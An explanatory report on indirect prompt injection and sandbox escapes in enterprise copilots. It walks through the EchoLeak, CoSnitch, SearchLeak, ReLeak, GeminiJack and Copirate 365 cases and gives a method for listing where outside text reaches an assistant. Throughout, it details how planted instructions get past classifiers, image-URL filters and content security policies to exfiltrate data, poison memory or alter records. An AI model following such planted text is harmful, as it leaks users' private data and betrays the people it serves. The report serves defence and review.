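# Sandbox escapes and hijacked tool use in enterprise copilots and low-code AI platforms

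## What enterprise copilots and low-code agents are, and how outside text can steer them

An enterprise copilot is an AI assistant built into workplace software. It reads a user's mail, files and chats to answer requests, and in many products it can also draft replies, update records or start approvals. Low-code platforms let staff build their own assistants from forms and blocks, with little programming. These assistants are usually agents, meaning language models that choose and call tools over several steps to carry out a task. A tool is any function the model can call, such as searching a mailbox or sending an email. These products are now common. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, put the number of paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats at 30 million in July 2026. Copilots and agents routinely read text from outside the organisation,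 and that text can change what they do.

Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini Enterprise come ready to use. Copilot's sources include emails, files, chats, meetings, the open web and anything the user attaches, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*. Gemini Enterprise, which Google Cloud describes as a search engine, assistant and agent platform in one, uses connectors to access other companies' software. A connector is a ready-made link that gives an agent tools for an outside service and the credentials to use them. Google supplies connectors for Confluence, Jira, SharePoint and ServiceNow, among others.

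Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce and ServiceNow's Now Assist are agent builders. They run in the vendor's cloud, but the customer decides what each agent reads and which tools it has. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* tells builders to describe the agent in plain language and then specify its knowledge sources, tools and triggers. A trigger starts the agent when an event occurs, so the agent may run without a user prompting it. Now Assist's tools include web searches and operations on records, according to ServiceNow's *Explore Now Assist AI agents*. (ServiceNow is changing the name; its *AI Agent Studio* page already uses the name "ServiceNow Otto AI Agents".) n8n and Langflow are workflow builders that an organisation can run on its own servers, in which case it holds the credentials and installs the security updates itself.

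These products overlap. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise frequently asked questions* advertises a no-code workbench in which any employee can build and share agents, so a company that has approved an assistant may find it has also approved an agent builder.

### The path of one request

Suppose a purchasing manager asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise this week's mail from suppliers. Copilot first searches for relevant material, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The search runs through Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's Microsoft 365 data, and Microsoft states that it returns only what the signed-in user has permission to open. Microsoft Search indexes the text of incoming messages, including text the sender has hidden from human readers, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that this indexing makes the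 text available to Copilot. The manager does not have to open the message first.

Copilot then assembles the context, the full text the model processes before it answers. It contains the vendor's standing instructions, the manager's sentence and the retrieved emails, including the outsider's words. According to Microsoft (2025), the software joins the external text to the user's prompt and gives the model the combined text. The model therefore receives a single stream of text, and any markers separating its parts are also text.

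The model may answer directly or call a tool. A tool call is a short piece of structured output that names the tool and gives its input values, such as the number of a supplier to look up. Software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Outside text can therefore also enter the context through tool results. For example, a supplier record may contain a comment that the supplier typed into a web form.

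Copilot processes the model's answer before displaying it. Microsoft says this processing includes further Graph queries, security and privacy reviews, and generating commands for the application. The manager then sees the answer, including any links and images.

Agentforce builds its context in much the same way. Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* covers the older of two builders; the newer one has been available since December 2025. In the older builder, the software assigns an incoming message to a "subagent", then merges that subagent's scope, instructions and available actions with the message and, typically, the last six turns of the conversation. Salesforce warns that these instructions do not replace coded business rules, because the model may not apply them the same way every time. A final check compares the answer with the instructions before the user sees it, but any action has already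 run by then.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A supplier can try to steer the summary by writing instructions into the email. If the model follows them as though the manager had given them, the supplier has carried out an indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept, demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and named email as one of the delivery routes. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the model. The attack also doesn't depend on a special file format, and Microsoft acknowledges that a plain text file will do.

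The weakness comes from how language models work. A model receives its context as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C points out that nothing in this computation distinguishes data from instructions. Developers do mark the parts of the context and train models to give more weight to the trusted parts, but the marks are input like everything else, so they shift the probabilities without enforcing a rule. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey from September 2026, similarly finds that this training reduces the risk without removing it, and adds that researchers have tested it mainly on models by themselves, with little evidence from deployed agents.

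In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C considers the comparison dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting a user's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and a security team that expects one may wait for a patch that never arrives. Willison worries that people also confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users themselves get a model to break its vendor's rules. A buyer can learn little from a vendor's jailbreak figures about how a model handles hostile email from a supplier.

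Stronger models follow planted instructions less often. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models that had tools and read hostile text. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%. One flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, never attempted it. In a related comparison, rewording the planted text to present the action as part of the user's task raised GLM-4.7's rate from 28% to 100%. These figures count attempts with simulated tools, so they are not breach rates, and newer models have appeared since. They suggest that the choice of model matters, but a low rate is still weak grounds for approving a system, because an attacker can reword the planted text and try again.

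### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they lack the authority to do themselves. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

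Hardy insists that the code was correct when its author wrote it. The compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which applied to a given write. In an ordinary coding error, a program departs from its design, and correcting the faulty line fixes it. At Tymshare, each part worked as designed, but the combination gave a user a power that nobody had intended to grant.

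In the supplier example, Copilot is the deputy. The outsider has no right to read the manager's mailbox, but Copilot has the manager's permissions and can read all of it. The attack succeeds without breaking Microsoft's rule that Copilot opens only what the user may open, because the manager is allowed to read everything the attacker wants.

Some authors use the term more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it to an agent with wider permissions than the person using it. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them from a database that the employee cannot open. An auditor has to look for outsiders acting with the user's authority as well as users acting with the agent's.

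Hardy's solution was to have each caller give the program a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. David C doubts that a similar solution exists for a language model, and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". David C says designers should assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If the organisation could not tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

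### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three conditions under which an attacker can use a confused assistant to steal data. The assistant must have access to private data, read untrusted text (any text that someone outside the organisation could have written or altered), and be able to send information out. Security staff call the result exfiltration, the movement of data out of the organisation to a place the attacker can read.

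The manager's request can combine all of these. Copilot can search the whole mailbox, and one of the week's emails contains an attacker's instruction to look up a competitor's prices. If the displayed answer can load an image from any web address, loading it can send the prices to the attacker as part of that address while the manager reads an ordinary summary.

Removing any one condition prevents the theft. If the model could read only the attacker's email, it would have no prices to collect. If retrieval excluded all outside email, the instruction would never reach the model, but the manager, who asked about suppliers, would get no summary either. Stopping data from being sent out disrupts the user least. The model may still follow the instruction and gather the prices, but only the manager, who could already read them, will see them.

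Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave, and he warns that customers who combine tools themselves lose this protection. If a purchasing team adds a connector that can call any web address, data can leave through that connector even if Microsoft has blocked leaks through images.

EchoLeak made the problem widely known. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe it as the first real-world attack of its kind to need no click from the victim. In December 2026 Cato AI Labs, part of the security vendor Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft had fixed all of them by 15 November, and Cato knew of no use against real victims.

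A planted instruction can do harm without sending any data out. If the manager's agent can edit supplier records, the instruction can replace a supplier's bank details, and the next payment goes to the attacker. Mellafe Zuvic built a demonstration around this kind of change to a payout account. In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published a case in which hidden text in a source document made Copilot in Word alter the figures in a report. Copilot also copied the hidden text into the finished file, where it could affect the next document made from that file. Constantin reports that 144 days after Måløy first reported the underlying flaw, Microsoft had issued two fixes and neither had closed it. Willison (2026) was not surprised that no mitigation covered the whole class of attack.

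An assistant that cannot exfiltrate data can therefore still falsify a record unless another control prevents it. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

### Misused tools, escaped code and how flaws get their numbers

In the supplier example, the model called tools it had permission to call, but for a purpose the manager never intended. Nobody broke any software. Many copilots also include a code interpreter, which runs code written by the model, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The interpreter works inside a sandbox, an environment meant to stop the code from reaching the network, the host machine or other users. A sandbox escape is a different kind of failure, in which the code gains access that the sandbox was meant to deny.

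Engineers can usually fix a sandbox escape like any other software flaw, because the code crossed an existing boundary. Misuse of a permitted tool crosses no such boundary, so the organisation has to change which calls it permits and who must approve them. An attacker may use both in one attack. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), from the research team at the security vendor Rubrik, shows how a malicious document can lead to a sandbox escape.

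Vendors and researchers identify individual flaws by CVE number, a public identifier, and rate their severity with a CVSS score from 0 to 10. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a tracking page for EchoLeak, shows two scores for the flaw, 9.3 (critical) and 7.5 (high), so a score quoted alone can mislead. According to the page, the 7.5 is based on judgements that an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by the victim, and that the main damage is to confidentiality. The score does not account for what a particular company keeps in its mailboxes.

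The EchoLeak record also carries a tag for flaws that exist only in a vendor's hosted service. Microsoft fixed this one on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The absence of a CVE number is weak evidence that a product is sound. Microsoft counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact. Mellafe Zuvic found that three widely available agent toolkits do not check by default whether the values in a tool call are authorised, but asserts no CVE against any of them.

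## Finding every place where an outsider can put text in front of the assistant

A reviewer can start by listing everything the assistant reads. The supplier in the earlier example used email, but a planted instruction can also arrive in a shared file, a web page or a link, so guarding only mailboxes leaves those routes open. *RovoBlast* (2026), Varonis' account of a flaw in Atlassian's assistant Rovo, warns that anything the model can read may end up working as an instruction. Varonis, like most firms that publish such findings, sells security products.

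### Three questions for each source

Each list should cover one product in one setting. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, reports that Microsoft now has more than 80 products called Copilot. Their tools differ. For example, Copilot in Outlook had no long-term memory when Rehberger last checked, although other versions did. The decision to approve Copilot in one application is therefore a poor guide to its risks in another.

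Most entries will come from the administrator's settings. In Gemini Enterprise, someone has to choose in advance which data sources the search can use, and every user's query can then draw on them, according to a report by the security firm Noma Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Asking the assistant can turn up more. When Varonis asked Rovo what it could read, the answer included Jira, Confluence, Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, relational databases, uploaded files, web pages and archives. A model can get this wrong, so the reviewer should check each item against the settings.

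For each source on the list, the reviewer then asks who can write to it, what the user has to do before the text reaches the model, and how long the text stays there. The table gives typical answers, but products vary, so the reviewer should confirm each cell for the system under review.

| Source | Who can write to it | What the user must do | How long the text lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar invitations | Anyone who can send to the user's address | Ask an ordinary question that leads the assistant to retrieve the item | Until someone deletes it |
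| Shared documents | Anyone who can edit the file, or share a new one with the user | Ask an ordinary question, or use the assistant inside the file | Until someone deletes the file and any copies |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post a comment | Ask for a summary, or ask something that starts a web search | As long as the page stays up; its owner can change it at any time |
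| Web forms | Anyone who can reach the form | Nothing, if a submission triggers the agent; otherwise ask about the record | As long as the record |
| Link parameters | Anyone who can get a link to the user | Click, and in some products also press Enter | One conversation, unless the prompt writes to memory |
| Added skills | The skill's author, and anyone who can alter it later | Add the skill once | Until someone removes it |
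| Stored memory | The user and, through the assistant, anyone whose text it reads | Nothing more, once the entry exists | Until the user deletes it |

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that a user adds to an agent to teach it a task. The agent is supposed to follow those instructions, so the reviewer should treat adding a skill as a decision to trust its author.

The third column corresponds to the distinction security researchers make between zero-click attacks, in which the victim does nothing beyond ordinary use, and one-click attacks, in which the victim has to open a link. Staff training can somewhat reduce one-click attacks, but it does little against zero-click attacks because the employee only asks the assistant a normal question.

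### Links that carry a prompt

Many assistants accept a prompt through their web address. As the assistant's page loads, it reads a parameter, which is a value included in the address, and copies it into the message box. Microsoft (2026) lists Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok among the assistants with this feature, which lets people share a ready-made question. An attacker can abuse it by putting a prompt in a link and persuading someone to click, which Varonis calls parameter-to-prompt injection. The link leads to a real Microsoft or Atlassian domain, so an employee who checks the domain will find nothing wrong.

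A prompt supplied through a link also arrives in a more trusted position than a hostile email. The system can mark a retrieved email as outside material, but a prompt from a link takes the place of the user's own message, which the model is meant to obey. The important check is therefore whether the user intended to send the prompt, and the page has to make it before the model receives the text. A simple way to do this is to require the user to press Enter.

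Varonis' *Reprompt* (January 2026) describes an attack in which that check was missing. One click opened Copilot Personal, the consumer product, in the victim's signed-in session and ran the attacker's prompt. Copilot then sent information about the user to the attacker's server by including it in the address it fetched. A safeguard removed sensitive data from the first such request but not from later ones. In a test, it removed a secret phrase from one request and let the same phrase through in the next.

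The server's replies contained further instructions, so the attacker could choose what to ask for next based on what Copilot had already sent. Requests in the demonstration included the victim's location and a summary of their last conversation. The exchange continued after the victim closed the chat. Inspecting the original link would not have shown what data Copilot would send, because most of the instructions came later. The attack needed no connectors. According to Varonis, Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time of publication, and it did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

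Varonis had by then reported a related flaw, CVE-2026-24301, which it named CoSnitch. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the ordinary parameter only filled the message box, and the user still had to press Enter. A second, undocumented parameter removed that step. In the account of Reprompt, however, the ordinary parameter alone ran the prompt. Varonis doesn't explain the difference, but Microsoft may have changed the page in the meantime.

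Varonis found the undocumented parameter in a Copilot response about why prompts could not run automatically. An inventory based on the vendor's documentation would have missed it. A reviewer can open a harmless pre-filled link in a test account, note whether the prompt runs, and repeat the test after updates. This test would detect the behaviour in Reprompt but not the one in CoSnitch, so it is safer to assume that one click is enough to run a prompt.

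In CoSnitch, one click gave the attacker's prompt the same access as the user's own requests. The prompt could make Copilot search Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive, if the user had connected them, and read the chat history and stored memory. During testing, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password in plain text. Copilot could then send out what it had collected by fetching a web address that contained the data, and the task finished even if the victim closed the tab immediately. Gmail worked as intended, but Copilot treated every request to read the mailbox as coming from the user.

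#### Which accounts CoSnitch exposed

Published accounts disagree about whether CoSnitch reached company accounts. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, names both Copilot Personal and 365 Copilot. Varonis may have added to the confusion by identifying the product as Copilot Personal but also writing about data leaving enterprises. Microsoft's advisory resolves the disagreement by listing only "Copilot Web" as affected, and Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026) reports that Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that enterprise customers were unaffected.

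The flaw can still matter to a company, because an employee may use the consumer product on a work computer and connect it to an account that holds work files. Waxell, itself a vendor, recommends finding out whether personal assistants are running on company machines before deciding whether to block them. A reviewer who lists only the assistants the company bought will miss this route.

Microsoft scored the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and rated it critical. Its advisory records no exploitation and requires no action from customers, because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Varonis also saw no evidence of real attacks. It reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and the fix came on 18 August 2026.

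#### The same weakness in enterprise products

Varonis found the same weakness in two enterprise assistants, Atlassian's Rovo and Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search. It named the Copilot attack SearchLeak. In Rovo, a link placed the attacker's text in the chat with no warning, confirmation request or label marking the text as external. The attacker did not need to know the victim's organisation, because Atlassian's site filled in the user's default one. Rovo then searched company material and could use its browsing agent to send the results to the public web.

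Varonis reports that getting past safeguards this way took little or no effort and that customers cannot fully uninstall Rovo. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* confirms that Atlassian has fixed the flaw. Customers can still limit the damage from the next flaw by disconnecting systems that Rovo doesn't need and turning off unused agents.

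Varonis advises users to read a pre-filled prompt before running it. This is sensible when the page waits for the user to press Enter, but it would not have helped against an attack like CoSnitch, in which the prompt ran as the page loaded. The vendor has to add the missing check and apply it to the first request and every later one that follows from the link.

### Documents that someone else can write

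A shared document can reach the model without anyone sending a suspicious link. Noma demonstrated this in Gemini Enterprise with an attack called GeminiJack, published on 8 December 2025. The attacker wrote instructions into a Google Doc, a calendar event or an email and shared it with an employee. When the employee later ran a routine search, the search retrieved the attacker's item along with genuine results.

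Gemini then followed both the employee's request and the attacker's. It searched the employee's Gmail, Calendar and documents for terms the attacker had chosen, and put the findings into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent the findings to the attacker's server. The permission check passed, as in the supplier example, and no effective check separated the text the employee had asked about from instructions to Gemini.

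Noma reported the flaw in June 2025 and worked with Google on a fix, which was in place by November. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the two products so that they no longer share model-based workflows. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* adds that Google has not disclosed the technical details, and quotes Noma's Sasi Levi as not knowing what the company changed. Noma says in its own post that the fix addresses the underlying confusion between instructions and content, but it is hard to see how Noma could be sure of that.

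Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not something a company can "solve" before moving on. A reviewer should therefore keep shared documents and calendar events on the list even after a flaw is fixed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that researchers at the security firm Miggo got Gemini to write summaries of private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in some company configurations. Google confirmed the finding and has since mitigated the flaw. Anyone listing a shared calendar as an input should also record who can read what the assistant writes there.

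Rehberger found a comparable route into Microsoft 365 Copilot and named the attack Copirate 365. In one demonstration, an attacker shared a Word document with the victim, who opened Copilot beside it and typed only a greeting. Instructions in the document made Copilot search the victim's mailbox for a particular email and display a small web page inside the chat. The page requested a font from the attacker's server, using a web address that contained the email's text. The attack worked in the desktop and online versions of Word and in Excel. Embrace The Red dates the first report to 16 October 2025 and the final fix to 5 March 2026.

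Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) reproduces the official record, which scores this flaw at only 5.3. Microsoft judged the attack difficult and counted it as needing user action. Rehberger describes it as needing only normal use of Copilot, which is how researchers define zero-click. EchoLeak also relied on normal use, but its published assessment was that the victim did not have to act. CVSS scores are therefore an unreliable way to fill in the table's third column. They are also a poor way for a company to rank these two flaws, since the consumer-only CoSnitch scored 8.8 while Copirate 365 exposed work mail.

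### Stored memory

Some assistants save facts and preferences and add them to the context of later conversations. An attacker who gets a single sentence into memory can therefore influence every conversation that follows. Microsoft introduced long-term memory to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and turned it on by default. The model saves an entry by calling a tool, so an attacker whose planted text can trigger tool calls may also be able to add entries to memory.

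Embrace The Red describes an attack in which Rehberger hid an instruction in the middle of a harmless-looking biography. When the user uploaded it and asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one and ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. Answering either yes or no led Copilot to save the attacker's entry. Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation, because the planted text ties the tool call to the user's next message, so the call seems to follow from something the user typed. The saved entry contained an instruction to send out any password that the user mentioned later, and Copilot did so in a new conversation that no longer involved the document.

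Planted text could also delete memories, which would let an attacker cover their tracks. Copilot displayed a small notice when it updated its memory, but according to Microsoft's documentation as of 13 April 2026, such changes left no entries in the company's audit log. Microsoft reported the memory flaws fixed in December 2025. Rehberger suspects that it did so by training the model to resist and by blocking incoming hostile content, which would make attacks less likely to succeed but still possible. He would prefer a firmer rule that the assistant save an entry by itself only when the user's original message clearly asks for it, and otherwise propose the entry and wait.

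In CoSnitch, the one-click link could read or change the user's Copilot memory, but Varonis also found a way to write to that memory without the link. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page made Copilot save an instruction to memory while returning an ordinary summary. The instruction stayed in force after the user changed passwords, ended all sessions and re-enrolled the device. In one test, the saved text made Copilot describe a known software flaw as harmless, which could mislead a security team without any data leaving the company.

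Businesses are already trying to insert instructions into other people's assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts that did this in links sent by email, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Most were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI, and the prompt also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made website plugins add such buttons. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft doesn't report how many attempts succeeded. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in Copilot.

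These figures show that people already use link parameters and memory together, though so far for marketing. A supplier could use the same method to try to make a purchasing manager's assistant favour its bids. Microsoft 365 Copilot users can view and delete saved memories in the personalisation settings, or turn memory off. Turning it off may be better for teams that make purchasing or security decisions until the company can monitor changes.

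### Entries that are easy to leave out

For each source the assistant reads, the reviewer should record the least trusted person who can edit it, whether or not that person works for the company. A list that only divides sources into "outside" and "inside" will miss insiders with few permissions. Suppose a contractor who can edit a project wiki but cannot open payroll files adds an instruction to a wiki page. When a human resources manager later asks the assistant about the project, the assistant reads that page with the manager's permissions, which include access to payroll. An outsider who takes over the contractor's account could do the same.

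Outside text also ends up in data stores that the company regards as its own. A support ticket may quote a customer's email, and a server log may record text that a visitor's browser sent. Access settings for the ticket system or the log list only employees, so the reviewer has to trace the text to its original source. Browser history is a less obvious example. The security firm Tenable showed that a malicious website could add entries containing instructions to a victim's history, and that Gemini took in those instructions when it drew on the history.

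Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust comments and forum posts that strangers leave there. Assistants can copy an outsider's text into new files, as Copilot in Word did when it carried hidden text from a source document into a finished report. A file that an employee created with an assistant may therefore contain an outsider's words, even though the employee appears as its author.

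The assistant's memory is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like a source. If a hostile document has caused the assistant to save an entry there, deleting the document doesn't remove the entry. The vendor's fix may not remove it either, since neither Varonis nor Rehberger reports that Microsoft removed entries saved before the repairs. After an incident, someone has to inspect the memory of each affected user.

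Vendors also add inputs after a company has approved a product. Rehberger was unsure when Microsoft had given Copilot its memory and noticed the change only when a new tool appeared. The web-page display that later leaked email appeared similarly in the autumn of 2025. An inventory made before those changes would have been out of date within a few months. The system's owner should therefore redo it whenever the vendor announces a feature or a colleague adds a connector, and also at fixed intervals in case a change goes unannounced.

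## Closing the routes by which an answer can carry data out

Even a complete list of sources will not keep every planted instruction away from the model. Microsoft advises organisations to expect some injections to succeed and to design their systems accordingly. A reviewer must therefore also find out how data could leave once the model has followed such an instruction. In most of the well-documented attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the data left while software was displaying or saving what Copilot had written.

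### How displaying an answer can leak data

Models usually write their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and images, and the application turns this text into a formatted page. To include an image, the model writes the image's web address. When the chat window displays the answer, the browser automatically requests the image from that address, as it does for images on any web page.

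A web address can carry information as well as a location. In the supplier example, the image's address contains the competitor's prices, so the attacker's server logs them when the browser requests the image. No image has to exist at that address, and the purchasing manager sees at most a broken-image icon.

Microsoft notes that the data can be encoded and can even be part of the server's name, so a filter that searches addresses for readable secrets would miss some leaks. A link can carry data the same way, but the user has to click it. An assistant with tools can also send data through a tool call. Microsoft even describes single-bit leaks, in which the model either calls a tool or doesn't, and the attacker watches for the effect. Such channels are hard to rule out, but they carry so little data that images, links and files deserve attention first.

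Leaking data through an assistant's answers is not new. Willison, who collects such cases under *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, calls leaks through Markdown images a common form of the attack.

### The usual barriers and their weak point

Vendors commonly use three barriers to stop these leaks.

Link removal deletes links and images that point outside a set of trusted sites. The software has to recognise every way of writing a link, because missing even one can let data out.

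Output cleaning, or sanitisation, deals with anything else in the answer that a browser would act on. It has to happen before the browser displays the answer. For example, the software can convert any HTML to plain text, which the browser shows without acting on it.

A content security policy lists the addresses from which a page may load images and other content. The vendor's server sends the list with the page, and the browser refuses to load images from any other site. This doesn't depend on recognising a hostile link, so the policy can stop a leak that the other barriers missed.

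However, the browser checks only the addresses it contacts itself. Some approved sites run services that fetch other addresses on request, for example to preview a link or analyse a picture. An attacker can make the model write an image address that leads to one of these services and contains the attacker's address with the stolen data attached. The browser allows the request because the service is on its list. The service's server then contacts the attacker's server, and the policy doesn't apply to this second request.

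Security researchers call this weakness server-side request forgery, and it is much older than language models. A vendor can avoid it by approving only sites that serve a fixed set of files, or by not displaying outside images at all. Microsoft approved a broader list of sites, and researchers used that list to get data out of Copilot in 2025 and again in 2026.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, now Cato AI Labs, reported the EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how a single email got past each of Copilot's defences.

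The attacker sent the email and waited for the recipient to ask Copilot something that would make it retrieve the message. To improve the odds, the attacker covered many subjects that employees ask about. Search systems of this kind often split a long message into pieces, so each piece could match a different question.

The first defence was a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions and block them before Copilot read them. It missed this email because the text read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned an AI assistant. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, but concedes that text like this is inherently hard to detect.

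Copilot's link filter failed next. It was meant to remove outside links from answers, but it recognised only the usual Markdown link syntax. An attacker could use another syntax to get a working link into the answer, though the victim still had to click it. The same gap existed for images, which load without a click.

The content security policy then stopped the browser from loading an image from the attacker's server. The researchers went through the more than 20 sites the policy approved, most of them Microsoft's own. They found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but only after the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Microsoft Teams service did the same without requiring an invitation, and they used it to send the data out.

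Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the user to a strange email, but the planted text suppressed those citations too. As Reddy and Gujral point out, the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image. The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files and messages retrieved for the question.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim sold a product meant to stop such attacks, but the technical account supports this claim because all the barriers that failed were Microsoft's.

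Willison, in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. It was new mainly because it worked against a widely used enterprise assistant without requiring a click. Microsoft had good reason to expect someone to try leaking data through an image.

### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) described CVE-2026-42824, a flaw in Copilot's Enterprise Search. The attacker put a prompt in a link, as in Reprompt, and one click ran it. The prompt instructed Copilot to search the victim's mail and put the subject line of a message into an image address.

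Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* why output cleaning failed. Copilot displays its answer piece by piece as the model writes it, but Microsoft's software neutralised HTML only after the model had finished, by wrapping the output so that the browser would treat it as text. Until then, the browser treated any image in the unfinished answer as real and requested it. The cleaning worked as designed, but the request had already sent the data out. This is a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first. Taler recommends cleaning each piece as it is displayed.

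The content security policy then let the request through because it went to Bing, which was on the approved list. Bing's search-by-image feature takes the address of a picture, and Bing's servers fetch the picture to analyse it. In this case the address belonged to the attacker and contained the subject line.

The subject line stolen in Varonis' demonstration contained a security code, which someone who already had the victim's password could use to complete a sign-in. The attack could also reach calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. The victim might have noticed Copilot working for a moment and then giving an odd answer, but by then the data had left.

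According to Taler, the attack needed all three weaknesses. If the prompt had not run from the link, the attacker could not have put HTML in the answer. If the answer had been cleaned earlier, the HTML would have been harmless, and if Bing had not relayed the request, the browser would have blocked it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it before Varonis published. But repairing any one of the weaknesses would have stopped this attack, so customers can't tell from the fix alone whether Microsoft repaired all three.

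Bing was already on the list of approved image sites that Ravia published in 2025. Checking whether each site on that list would fetch a URL on request, once EchoLeak was known, could have revealed the problem a year earlier.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026 Cato AI Labs published three more ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The announcement, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), presents them as a return to the subject one year after EchoLeak. As in EchoLeak, all three begin with an email that Copilot retrieves to answer an ordinary work question. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot did not carry out direct commands but accepted instructions that looked like legitimate requests. The injection defences therefore failed for much the same reason as in EchoLeak.

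In CVE-2026-124115, Copilot put confidential data into an image address in its answer. When the browser loaded the image, Bing fetched it from the attacker's server and passed on the data in the request. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) compares this route to the one in SearchLeak, though this attack needed no clicks and SearchLeak needed at least one. The content security policy failed again because Bing, an approved site, relayed the request.

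**A link in a generated file (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint. The planted instruction made it save a file containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers processed the file in the background and followed the link, which sent the data out. According to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026), the requests arrived one to eight minutes after the chat ended, and the user never had to open the file.

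A content security policy could not have stopped this leak, because it controls what a browser loads and no browser was involved. A check was needed on Microsoft's servers, which requested an outside address simply because a saved file contained it.

**The code interpreter (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot ran code that sent confidential data straight to an outside server. Microsoft documents the interpreter's sandbox as having no incoming or outgoing network traffic, but the researchers got past that restriction. Antipov reports a severity score of 8.6, up from an initial 7.4. Agents made with Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

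According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft closed the code interpreter route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The fixes were on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install, although Pixel Magazine considers the problem solved for anyone who keeps Microsoft 365 up to date. When the report appeared, two of the three CVE entries were still only reserved, so a security team that looked them up would have found no details.

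The table compares the cases.

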